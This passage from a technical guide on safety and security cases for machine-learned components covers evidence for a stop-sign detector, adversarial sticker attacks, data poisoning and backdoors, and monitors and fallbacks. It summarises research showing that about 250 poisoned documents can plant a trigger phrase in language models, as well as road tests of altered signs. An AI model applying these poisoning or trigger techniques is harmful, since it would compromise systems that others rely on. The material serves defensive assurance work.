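| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure is precise but doesn't show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues give fog at dawn or dusk as an example of a situation where performance looks adequate but more testing is needed. That seems too generous, because a conventional 95% interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%. Even these few observations suggest that the detector is much worse in fog than on a clear day.

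The prior visibly affects the estimate when data are scarce. In fog, changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raises the estimate from 22% to 28%. The data include only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, but the method still gives an estimated detection rate of 33% for such trucks. A safety case should therefore show the counts next to the estimates. The method also treats each person as an independent trial, even though several may be in one image, and gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Herd and colleagues intend it for data from vehicles in service, but so far they have tested it on stored images and a synthetic simulation.

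### What different kinds of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification data | A miss rate for the conditions in the sample | Rates in conditions with few samples |
| Simulation | Comparisons between versions; behaviour in scenes too dangerous to stage | A real-world miss rate |
| Augmented images | The level of haze or damage at which performance falls | Performance in real fog; how often fog occurs |
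| Formal proof | The absence of errors within a defined region around an image | Performance on other images |
| Shadow running | A miss rate on real roads with the vehicle's own hardware | What happens when the system controls the brakes |

#### Independent verification data

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass or fail criterion for each test case, and tests of both the components and the complete AI system. The hard cases in his verification data help find weaknesses, but they make the overall score unsuitable as an estimate of performance in service.

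The team can keep two test sets, a random sample of approaches to support the claimed miss rate and a challenge set of difficult cases to support the robustness claim. It should report the two results separately or, if it combines them, weight the difficult cases by how often they occur.

#### Simulation

A simulator can produce a million approaches overnight, and the correct answer is known for each one. The *Reliability Assessment* paper, which used a simulated underwater vehicle for one of its case studies, sets three conditions for evidence from simulation. The developer must be able to justify the simulator's fidelity, the scenarios must cover enough of the domain, and the developer must check the simulation with some real testing.

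Comparing miss rates, as suggested earlier for synthetic images, also works for a simulator. Suppose the detector misses 12 of 300 signs in real heavy rain and 3 of 300 in simulated rain. If the true miss rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur only about 4% of the time, so the simulated rain is probably too easy.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because even if the detector misses nothing in 300 real and 300 simulated approaches, the real miss rate could still be as high as 1%. A million simulated approaches therefore can't support a claim of one miss in 10,000. To validate the simulator at that level, the team would need about as many real approaches as the simulation was meant to replace. It is better to use the simulator to search for failures and then confirm them on the road. Simulation can also test how the braking software responds to missed or late detections,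 since that doesn't require realistic images.

#### Augmented images

If the team adds ten levels of haze to each of 100 photographs, it has 1,000 images but only 100 different signs. The results can show how much haze the detector tolerates on those signs, but not how often it would miss other signs. Artificial haze also leaves out other effects of fog, such as droplets on the lens.

#### Formal proof

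Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined region, where a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The usual property for a classifier h is called pointwise robustness:

h(x + δ) = h(x) for every change δ in the permitted region

A learned model can behave erratically between two tested inputs, so a proof that covers a whole range of inputs can rule out errors that tests might miss. For example, a team might test an image at haze levels of 0.4 and 0.5 and miss an error at 0.45.

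Hawkins used DeepCert, which combines tests with formal proofs, to get the haze result described earlier. He wanted to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The result gives the model's average precision as haze increases, but no human score to compare it with. DeepCert was designed for image classifiers, so the safety case would also have to explain whether a proof covers a sign's position as well as its class.

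Bloomfield and colleagues doubted in 2019 that proofs of this kind could give much confidence in perception systems. They argued that the permitted regions were arbitrary, that common measures of distance between images did not match what people see, and that nobody could list all future images. Proofs about more general behaviour required a precise specification, which perception lacks. A physically meaningful region, such as a range of haze, partly answers the first two objections but not the third. If the team proves robustness for a sample of images, each image is still one trial, so the team needs about 30,000 images to support a claim of one in 10,000.

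Proofs also become harder as networks grow. The annual neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs tools on shared sets of networks and properties, and its results can help a team judge whether a proof is practical. Many of its image tasks test whether small pixel changes can alter a classifier's answer. The team should look for a task that resembles its own in both network size and property, because a tool that can verify a large classifier may not be able to prove that a detector's boxes stay in the right place.

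#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the detector runs in a moving vehicle while a person drives as usual, and its output is recorded but doesn't control anything. This tests the detector in real weather, on real roads and on the vehicle's own computer, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. If 1,000 vehicles each drive 10,000 miles a year, they pass about two million stop signs in that year, which is enough to show rare failures.

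The difficulty is finding out when the detector was wrong. The team can look for places where the driver stopped and the detector reported nothing, or where a road survey lists a sign. If the driver also missed the sign and the survey is out of date, nobody will notice the error. Suppose these checks find a fraction d of all misses. The sample size becomes:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd)

If the checks find only half the misses, the team needs about 59,900 approaches without a recorded miss, twice as many as before. It can estimate d by having people review a random sample of approaches in full.

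Shadow running also can't test the effects of the system's own decisions. A human driver may slow down early, which gives the camera more time to find the sign than it would have under automated control. A false detection doesn't make the vehicle brake, so other drivers don't react to it. The team still needs tests on a closed track and supervised driving with the system in control. If the developers change the detector during the shadow run, they have to restart the count.

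### Choosing a mix of evidence

It makes sense to look for failures with cheap evidence first and to count them with expensive evidence later. For the stop-sign detector, the work could go as follows:

1. Define one trial as an approach to a sign, and fix the limit, the confidence level and the number of misses allowed.
2. Calculate the number of approaches, then increase it to allow for repeated signs and for misses that the checks may overlook.
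3. Use simulation, augmented images and suggestions from experienced drivers to find weak conditions. The developers can see these results and improve the detector.
4. Choose the most dangerous combinations of conditions and collect real approaches for each one.
5. Use formal proof where the team can define a meaningful region and the network is small enough for the available tools.
6. Freeze the detector and run the verification test once, on data that the developers haven't seen.
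7. Run the same version in shadow mode for a number of approaches fixed in advance.
8. If the evidence falls short, collect more under a new plan, weaken the claim, narrow the operating domain or add another control.

Step 8 matters most when the team can't get enough trials. Suppose it finds only 300 approaches in heavy rain after dark and the detector misses none. That result supports a claim of at most one miss in 100 approaches, not one in 1,000. The team can keep the vehicle off the road in those conditions or show that the vehicle's other controls can cope with the higher miss rate. It should not add 2,700 simulated approaches and report a total of 3,000.

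### Signs of weak test evidence

A reviewer can often find problems in a test report without repeating the test. These signs are worth checking:

- The report gives the number of frames or miles but not the number of different signs.
- It gives a percentage without the number of trials. "No misses in fog" could describe 3,000 approaches or three.
- It adds together results from several software versions.
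- The developers used the verification data to choose between models, or saw which images the detector got wrong.
- It combines real and simulated trials in one total.
- The team chose the prior, the number of misses allowed or the end of the test after seeing some results.
- The share of night, rain and hidden signs in the test is missing, or nobody has compared it with service.
- The team excluded failures afterwards because the sign was "too dirty" or the light was "unusual". If those conditions are in the operating domain, the failures count. If they aren't, the team should also exclude every success in the same conditions and show that the vehicle can recognise when it has left the domain.

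## Evidence against deliberate attack, and for components that do security work

The attack claim for the stop-sign detector is that an attacker who can cover up to 10% of a sign with stickers and try 10,000 designs will find none that makes the vehicle miss the sign. A low average error rate is not evidence for this claim, because the average gives almost no weight to inputs that occur only when an attacker creates them.

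Suppose one in a million random sticker patterns makes the detector miss a sign. A test team that tried 30,000 random patterns would have a 97% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a similar detector can instead improve a pattern step by step, and may need far fewer attempts.

An average can also hide an attack in progress. The fleet of 4,000 vehicles in the previous section makes about 24,000 approaches a day, and the main claim allows 2.4 misses among them. A sticker at one busy junction could cause two misses every day, and the fleet would still meet the claim if it missed no other signs.

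### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by when the attacker acts, what the attacker wants, and what access and knowledge the attack needs. Four of the kinds of attack it covers matter most for the detector.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | Would an ordinary test reveal it? |
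|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated input (evasion) | After the vehicle enters service | A way to change what the camera sees | No, because the test images contain no such input |
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Control of some training images or labels | Perhaps, if the attack makes the detector miss ordinary signs |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | During training, then again in service | Control of some training data, and a way to show the trigger to the camera | No, unless the trigger happens to be in the test images |
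| Tampered model file | After training, or at a supplier | Access to the file, the software that builds it or the update channel | Only if the team tests the altered file |

In the earlier example of the labelling contractor, the small yellow mark was a hidden trigger, because the detector would still find every unmarked sign. In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the attacker doesn't control the labels and alters only the images. Every label is then correct, so a label audit would find nothing.

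Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks that disrupt a model's service by increasing the time or energy it uses. In a vehicle, these attacks could cause late output, which already has its own hazard entry.

The attacker's knowledge affects how a team should test. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. A manufacturer can easily run white-box tests on its own detector, and the results still hold if someone later steals the weights.

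### Threat rows for the stop-sign detector

The hazard entry for a missed stop sign lists four malicious causes, and each needs a row in the security team's threat list. The rows below are illustrative.

| Threat | Asset | Attacker's access | Path | Effect on the vehicle | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Camera's view of the sign | Can reach the sign and test designs on a similar vehicle | Puts stickers on up to 10% of the sign | Misses that sign on every approach | Tracking across frames; stored map | Adaptive sticker tests on a closed track |
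| T2 | Training labels | Works for the labelling contractor | Changes the labels of signs with a certain mark | Misses any sign with that mark | Label audit; second contractor for a sample | Audit results; trial with planted errors |
| T3 | Weights | Can write to the build server or update channel | Replaces the model file | Makes whatever errors the attacker chose, in every updated vehicle | Signed model files | Attempts to install altered and unsigned files |
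| T4 | The sign itself | Can reach the sign | Covers or removes it | Misses that sign until someone restores it | Stored map | Track test without the sign |

The team joins the two records by replacing the list under "malicious causes" in the hazard entry with links to T1 to T4, and linking each threat row back to the hazard. The entry's "attack tests (not yet done)" becomes four items, each with its own status. If the braking engineers later remove the stored map, they can see from the links that T1 loses one of its controls and T4 loses its only control.

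The table has no probability column because nobody can estimate how often a person will decide to attack. Access and effort are easier to judge. T4 needs no technical skill, and improving the detector does not stop it. A sticker is more useful to an attacker than covering the sign only if it stays in place longer. Human drivers would notice and report a covered sign, but a few stickers might stay up for weeks. The team should therefore test small, inconspicuous designs first.

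### Road tests of altered signs

Researchers have altered traffic signs to fool detectors since at least 2017. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list six studies that used stickers or printed posters to hide real signs or make false ones appear. Most of the studies attacked only academic models, and the two that also tested commercial vehicles each used one vehicle model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, which it described as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. These studies showed that the attack was possible but couldn't show how many cars were vulnerable.

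Wang and colleagues reproduced three published methods for hiding road signs and used each to design stickers against two publicly available detectors. They then tested the stickers on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, which they had borrowed or rented and whose software they couldn't inspect. Two of the models recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five sign functions to test. The researchers drove each of the 30 combinations of method, detector and sign function three times.

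The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of their stickers on unfamiliar models.

The 6.67% figure is also an average over choices that the attacker gets to make, so it doesn't measure the risk to a driver. Both successful designs hid the stop sign from the same car. An attacker who knew that car's weakness would have succeeded in every run. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have needed to try at most six designs, far fewer than the 10,000 that the attack claim allows.

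The failures are also weaker evidence than they look. If a design fails in all three runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 63%. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The attack might work more often at normal speeds.

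Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. They put a sign in front of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. When the researchers accounted for this, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

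However, memory can't explain the results for stop signs. The car that failed had a memory, while the car without one resisted all six designs. The cars may differ in their detectors or in how their makers tuned them, but the researchers couldn't see either. A manufacturer can't assume its own car is safe just because most of the tested cars were.

### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

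Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a large dataset is harder to poison than a small one, as security teams' common habit of thinking of poisoning as a percentage suggests. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, but the researchers added the same number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500) to each dataset. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

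The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model.

In smaller experiments, the researchers continued training an existing model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The model behaved normally without the trigger, and even with a similar phrase, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

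None of these models processed images, so the figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples an attack on a stop-sign detector would need. A detector might need fewer because its dataset is smaller, or more because the trigger has to work at different distances and in different light. The attack itself is relevant to detectors, since Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers first invented hidden triggers for image models. The warning about percentages also reasonably applies, so a safety case shouldn't argue that poisoning is harmless because an attacker could alter only 0.1% of the images.

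The size of the label audit depends on how many altered labels the attacker needs. If the attacker needs 200 among 100,000 images, a random check of about 1,500 images has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 50 are enough, the check has to cover about 6,000 images for the same chance. The team can estimate how many an attacker would need against its own detector by training test copies with different numbers of altered labels and observing when their behaviour changes.

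The finding also weakens one piece of official advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies in four countries, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues reported five months later that mixing extra clean data into the training made little difference. The advice may still work for some image models, but a team should test it before relying on it.

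### What counts as evidence

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published a general standard for AI security, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. It requires developers and operators to build AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify how strong the attacker is, so no test could show that a system complies. The attack claim is testable because it limits the attacker's stickers, attempts and access. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk despite all controls, which is a good reason to state the remaining risk.

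#### Provenance controls

The trace described earlier helps a team find poisoned images once it knows an attack has happened. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The NSA recommends a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite, in which each person signs the changes they make. If the dataset's database fails its certificate check, the team should abort the training run.

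Data from the web needs extra care because anyone can buy a website's address once its registration expires and replace the images there. According to the NSA, an attacker could often gain enough control of a dataset this way to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. A developer can defend against this by comparing each download with a hash that the dataset's curator recorded.

The best evidence for these controls is a trial in which someone tries to change a label without leaving a record. The team still needs the label audit even if the record is perfect, because a contractor's employee can deliberately enter a wrong label and sign it while following the procedure.

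#### Signed artefacts

A digital signature on a model file shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly that file. ETSI requires developers to release hashes of the model components they supply to others. A hash alone is weaker protection, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. The developer should sign the final version, after compressing it for the vehicle's chip.

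The evidence for T3 is a test in which the vehicle refuses an altered file, an unsigned file and an old file with a valid signature. Testers can easily forget the old file, but an attacker could use it to bring back a weakness that the developer has already fixed. A signature can't show that the approved model is free of hidden triggers. If the team reuses weights from another project, as Hawkins did, any triggers in those weights will be signed along with the rest of the model.

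#### Adaptive red-team tests

In a red-team test, specialists try to attack the system as a real adversary would. The test is adaptive if they know about the defences and design their attacks to get round them. A defence may pass a non-adaptive test only because nobody designed an attack against it. Wang and colleagues designed their stickers against other detectors, so their tests were not adaptive.

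A test that finds no successful attack could mean that the detector is strong or that the testers are weak. To tell these apart, the team can first give the testers a detector with a known weakness. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they checked their copies of published attacks before the driving tests. These succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of attempts, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so weak copies probably don't explain why the attacks failed on most of the cars.

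The test report should state what the testers knew, how many sticker designs they tried, how many of those they printed and drove past, and the agreed point for stopping. If even one sticker works, the claim is false, no matter how many others failed. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills and a new round of security tests after each major update.

#### Proofs within a stated bound

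A proof can cover every sticker within a limit, including designs that no tester would think of. For one image x of a stop sign, the property might be:

h(x with patch δ at position k) = stop sign, for every δ and every k, if δ covers at most 10% of the sign

Like the haze proof described earlier, this one applies only to the images that the team analysed, and it doesn't extend to a sticker that covers 12%. If the proof succeeds for 80% of a sample of images, that doesn't mean an attack has a 20% chance of success, because an attacker would look for signs that resemble the unproven 20%.

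Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under certain conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Many defences are in use only because they appear to work, and new attacks may defeat them. For the stop-sign detector, the road tests make it doubtful that any team could support the attack claim from the detector alone. The team will probably have to narrow the claim or rely on other parts of the vehicle.

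### Shared controls and conflicting ones

Signed model files can let one mechanism and one set of tests support both the safety case and the security case. If the vehicle verifies the signature whenever it loads the weights, it will reject a file that an attacker replaced or a faulty memory chip corrupted. Safety engineers often use a simple checksum instead, which is enough for random memory errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can calculate a new checksum for the altered file.

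Remembering signs can strengthen the safety case but weaken the security case. If a lorry hides a stop sign after the first detection, the vehicle still stops. Memory also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign. But an attacker who shows the camera a false stop sign needs to fool the detector only once.

For illustration, suppose the vehicle has five separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack fools the detector at each one with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With memory, the attacker's chances are:

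Hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ = 3.1%

Creating a false sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%

Wang and colleagues also found that the gap can exceed 93 percentage points. Real detections are not independent, as the earlier traffic-sign data showed, but the effect has the same direction. If the safety team added a longer memory to reduce missed signs, it could unknowingly help an attacker stop vehicles on a motorway.

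Neither team can settle this alone. They could require more detections before the vehicle stores a sign, but then it would miss more real signs that are visible only briefly. The hazard entries for missed signs and false signs should both list the memory as a control and name its harmful effect. Training a detector against manipulated images raises the same problem. It lowered the detector's average precision in the small-vehicle trial described earlier, so it might improve the security case while making the safety case worse.

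### An intrusion detector at a water plant

Some learned components do security work themselves, such as a model that watches a water treatment plant's control network for signs of an intruder. Attackers have long targeted such tools. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

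Suppose the network carries a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. All these figures are illustrative. If b is the share of events that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

bD / (bD + (1 − b)F) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Staff would get about 1,010 alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds, and 99% of them would be false. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the plant would need more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Improving detection to 100% would add one real alarm every ten days. Cutting false alarms to 20 a day would make a third of the alarms real, without improving the detector's ability to find attacks.

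Overall accuracy is useless here. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of events.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) makes the same point about base rates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with partner agencies in six other countries for operators of operational technology (computers that control physical equipment). It advises operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events, and warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

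#### Claims for the detector

The plant needs several claims, because a detector can find intruders well and still endanger the process. The limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | For each attack technique on the plant's list, the detector raises an alarm within one minute in at least 95% of attempts | Staged attacks on a copy of the network |
| Alarm load | Staff receive at most 20 false alarms a day | Several months of alarm-only running, including maintenance and storms |
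| Manipulation | An intruder who sends traffic for six months can't teach the detector to accept an attack on the list | Adaptive red-team test |
| Genuine commands | The detector blocks at most one genuine command to close a chemical valve in ten years | Replayed commands; inspection of the rule that exempts them |

False alarms are easy to measure because nearly every event is harmless, and a single day provides a million examples. The detection claim is much harder to support. The plant may never have recorded a real intrusion, so the 99% has to come from staged attacks. It isn't the probability of catching the next intruder, who may use a technique that the staged attacks didn't include.

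The manipulation claim matters most if the detector keeps updating its baseline for normal traffic. The NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is a sensible first guess, but an intruder could change the traffic slowly so that the effect looks like drift, and a hidden trigger would cause no change until someone used it.

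#### When the detector can block commands

So far the detector only raises alarms. If the plant lets it block messages, a false alarm can stop the plant from working properly. Suppose the plant sends ten commands a day to close a valve that adds disinfectant to drinking water. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would block three or four of these commands a year.

A model trained on ordinary days may mistake the most important commands for attacks more often than average. In an emergency, staff send unusual commands in quick succession, perhaps from a backup console at three in the morning. The hazard entry therefore has to cover emergencies explicitly.

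| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Disinfectant keeps flowing into drinking water after a command to close the valve |
| Operating conditions | Automatic blocking switched on; normal running, maintenance and emergency shutdown |
| Failure mode | False detection: the detector treats a genuine close command as malicious and blocks it or delays it by more than two seconds |
| Accidental causes | Emergencies that the training data barely covered; a replaced controller or new console; an overloaded detector |
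| Malicious causes | Traffic that makes genuine commands look suspicious; poisoned records of normal traffic; a replaced model file |
| Severity | Overdosed water reaches customers; could injure many people |
| Tolerable rate | One blocked close command in ten years from accidental causes |
| Controls | Fixed rule that lets authenticated close commands through without consulting the model; alarm if the valve doesn't confirm that it has closed; hand-operated valve |
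| Linked claim | The claim about genuine commands |
| Evidence | Replay of recorded commands and emergency drills; inspection and test of the fixed rule; timing test under full load; red-team test (not yet done) |
| Owner | The process safety engineer, by name; the network security engineer, by name |
| Reopen if | The team retrains the model or changes its threshold; the plant replaces a controller; someone edits the fixed rule; the detector blocks any genuine command |

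The tolerable rate is one blocked command in 36,500. Supporting this by testing the model would take about 109,000 close commands without a block, or 30 years of plant operation. The fixed rule is better because it is conventional software that an engineer can read and test, and the claim no longer depends on the model's error rate.

CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommends limiting AI control that has no human in the loop. The plant could have a person approve each block, but this check works only if the alarm-load claim holds, because someone who receives a false alarm every minute and a half will approve blocks without looking or ignore the requests. CISA also tells operators to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass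 it.

The fixed rule weakens security because the detector would not stop an intruder who took over an authenticated controller from closing the valve. The plant would then supply water without enough disinfectant, which is listed as a separate hazard. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how long staff have to respond to each problem. If an overdose reaches customers within minutes and a loss of disinfectant takes hours to become dangerous, the plant should exempt the close command and leave the open command under the detector's control.

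## Monitors, second channels and fallbacks

The water plant could rely on a fixed rule instead of a claim about its model. No fixed rule can recognise a stop sign, but other parts of the vehicle can reduce the claims that the safety case needs about the detector. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety covers several ways to do this, including limits on behaviour, switching and diverse redundancy.

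| Arrangement | In the stop-sign example | What it leaves to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the output | A rule ignores stop signs on motorways | Every miss, because a silent detector gives the rule nothing to limit |
| Diverse second channel | The vehicle also brakes for signs on a stored map | Signs that the map lacks too |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | The vehicle slows down when the image looks unlike the training images | Misses in familiar-looking images |
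| Switch to a simpler controller | A fixed program takes over near a junction | Cases where nothing triggers the switch in time |

An output limit is usually the easiest safeguard to assure, because an engineer can read and test the rule. For example, if the vehicle ignores stop signs on motorways, it can't stop there because it mistook an advertising board for one, and the claim about false detections only has to cover other roads. However, the vehicle would ignore a real stop sign that a road crew put up on a motorway, so the hazard log needs an entry for that.

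### A map check behind the detector

Suppose the detector misses one sign in 1,000, ten times as many as the main claim allows. The vehicle also has a stored map, and it brakes if either source reports a sign. If the map catches 90% of the detector's misses, the remaining miss rate is:

1/1,000 × 0.1 = 1/10,000

The vehicle now meets the main claim with a detector that doesn't meet it alone. But the 90% has to be the share of the detector's misses that the map catches, which may be lower than the share of all signs on the map. A new road may be missing from the map and also have a layout that the training images didn't cover. Fog can defeat both sources if the vehicle finds its position on the map by recognising landmarks with the same camera. If the map catches only half of the misses:

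1/1,000 × 0.5 = 1/2,000

The vehicle would miss five times as many signs, one every 10,000 miles instead of one every 50,000. The detector would have to improve to one miss in 5,000 to make up the difference.

A simple model shows how quickly shared causes use up the benefit. Let p be the detector's miss rate, s the share of its misses whose cause also defeats the map completely, and q the map's failure rate on the other misses. The residue is:

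r = p × (s + (1 − s)q)

| Share of misses with a shared cause (s) | Signs missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 44% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The map reduces the testing needed only if the team has separate evidence that the map and the detector fail independently. With the map, the detector has to support a claim of only one miss in 1,000, which takes 2,995 approaches instead of 29,956. But the team also has to show that the map catches 90% of the detector's misses. By the zero-failure formula, that takes 29 misses, all caught by the map, and the team would need about 29,000 approaches to collect them. With evidence of independence, the team could instead compare the map with a survey of 29 randomly chosen signs.

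Shadow running can supply the misses. The 1,000 vehicles in the earlier example pass two million stop signs a year, so a detector that misses one in 1,000 would miss about 2,000 of them. To find these misses, the team needs an independent road survey or people who review a random sample of the recordings. If it instead searched for places where the same map lists a sign and the detector reported none, it would find only misses that the map catches, and the measured catch rate would be 100%.

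### Evidence about shared causes

A second channel that works differently from the first is more useful than an identical copy. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. Design diversity is the established defence against such faults. For learned components, the team also has to check whether the channels were built from the same data or by the same people.

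| Shared cause | How it could defeat both channels | Evidence to gather |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two networks never saw a sign in heavy rain after dark | Compare the manifests; test both networks on the conditions that each one lacks |
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides the sign and the landmarks that locate the vehicle | Cover, blur and disconnect the camera, and record what still works |
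| Labels | The same contractor skipped angled signs in the training images and the map survey | Compare labellers and instructions; resurvey a sample of angled signs |
| Supplier | The map company finds signs by running the same detector on its own images | Ask how the supplier made each product; check the map at places where the detector fails |

The supplier row is easy to overlook because a map doesn't look like a learned component. If the same detector built the map, the map will tend to lack the signs that the detector misses. A sticker on a sign would leave the map intact, but an attacker may also be able to reach both channels through one update server.

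*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports experiments that measured shared error between binary classifiers trained on separate data and separate input features. For classifiers that are right 60% of the time, the measure is 0 if their errors are independent and 0.24 if they are identical. The measured values were of the order of 0.01, which is close to independence. At 0.01, two such classifiers would both be wrong on about 17% of inputs, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

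The same degree of dependence would be serious for the stop-sign detector, whose failures are rare. A value of 0.01 out of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation coefficient ρ of about 0.04. If the detector fails with probability p and the map with probability q, both fail with probability:

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the detector misses 0.1% of signs, the map lacks 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.04, both miss about one sign in 2,000, so the map catches only about half of the detector's misses. Even if the map lacked every sign that the detector missed, the correlation would be only 0.095. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a "negligible" correlation for a backup that never helps. A reviewer should ask what share of the first channel's failures the second one caught, and how many failures the test included.

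Two networks that use the same camera can't have separate input features, so their errors are probably more dependent than those in the experiments. Even inputs that look unrelated don't guarantee independent errors. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) describes a search through a benchmark collection that found three datasets whose features had low correlation. On one of them, a mushroom dataset, the classifiers' errors were still not independent.

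Reused weights can also cause two models to fail together. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines correlation separately for two models fine-tuned from the same base model. If both of a vehicle's detectors started from the truck network in Hawkins's example, they could fail on the same inputs as that network, even if they were later trained on different images.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

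A detector of unfamiliar input compares a new image with the model's training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The National Academies recommend one for every learned component. The safety cage in SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system mentioned earlier, is such a detector.

Such a monitor helps only with misses that unfamiliar images cause. Suppose these make up 30% of all misses and the monitor flags 80% of them. Even if the vehicle responds safely to every alarm, the miss rate falls by only 24%. The monitor may not flag a small, dim sign of a familiar type.

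The 80% is difficult to establish. Testers can hold some types of unusual image back from training and count how many the monitor flags, but the result depends on the mix of types in the test set. A monitor might, for example, flag 95% of signs with graffiti but only 20% of signs on electronic displays. Its detection rate would then be 57.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 87.5% on one with nine graffiti signs for every display. Neither figure shows how often the monitor would flag a type of sign that nobody thought to include.

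The National Academies make the general point that these estimates assume the known novelties represent future ones, an assumption nobody can test before deployment. A published error rate for a novelty detector therefore describes its performance on particular datasets. It can help a team choose between monitors, but the safety case needs a test on the vehicle's own images, with a separate result for each type of novelty.

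The threshold also has to keep false alarms tolerable. If one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 80% of unfamiliar approaches and 1% of ordinary ones, about 93% of its alarms are false.

Most novelty detectors are themselves learned, so they need their own hazard entries, data requirements and tests. Some use the internal features of the model they monitor, so the detector and the model can both miss what makes an object new.

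A vehicle can check some limits of its operating domain without a learned monitor. Satellite positioning identifies the road, and a fixed rule can compare a rain sensor's reading with the hazard entry's limit of 0.77 cm per hour. Visibility is harder to check, because the vehicle may have to estimate it with a camera and another learned model, which can also be wrong in fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed live readings of fog, light and speed into a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model, to estimate how far the object detector can be trusted at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is. The vehicle could slow down when confidence falls, provided the team has shown that the detector misses more objects when confidence is low.

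### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, an unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. When the system approaches the edge of its safe conditions, a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers safely, and each application needs its own switching rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify that controller.

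For aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for this pattern. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. The designer builds a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. These parts must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, but the learned function need not.

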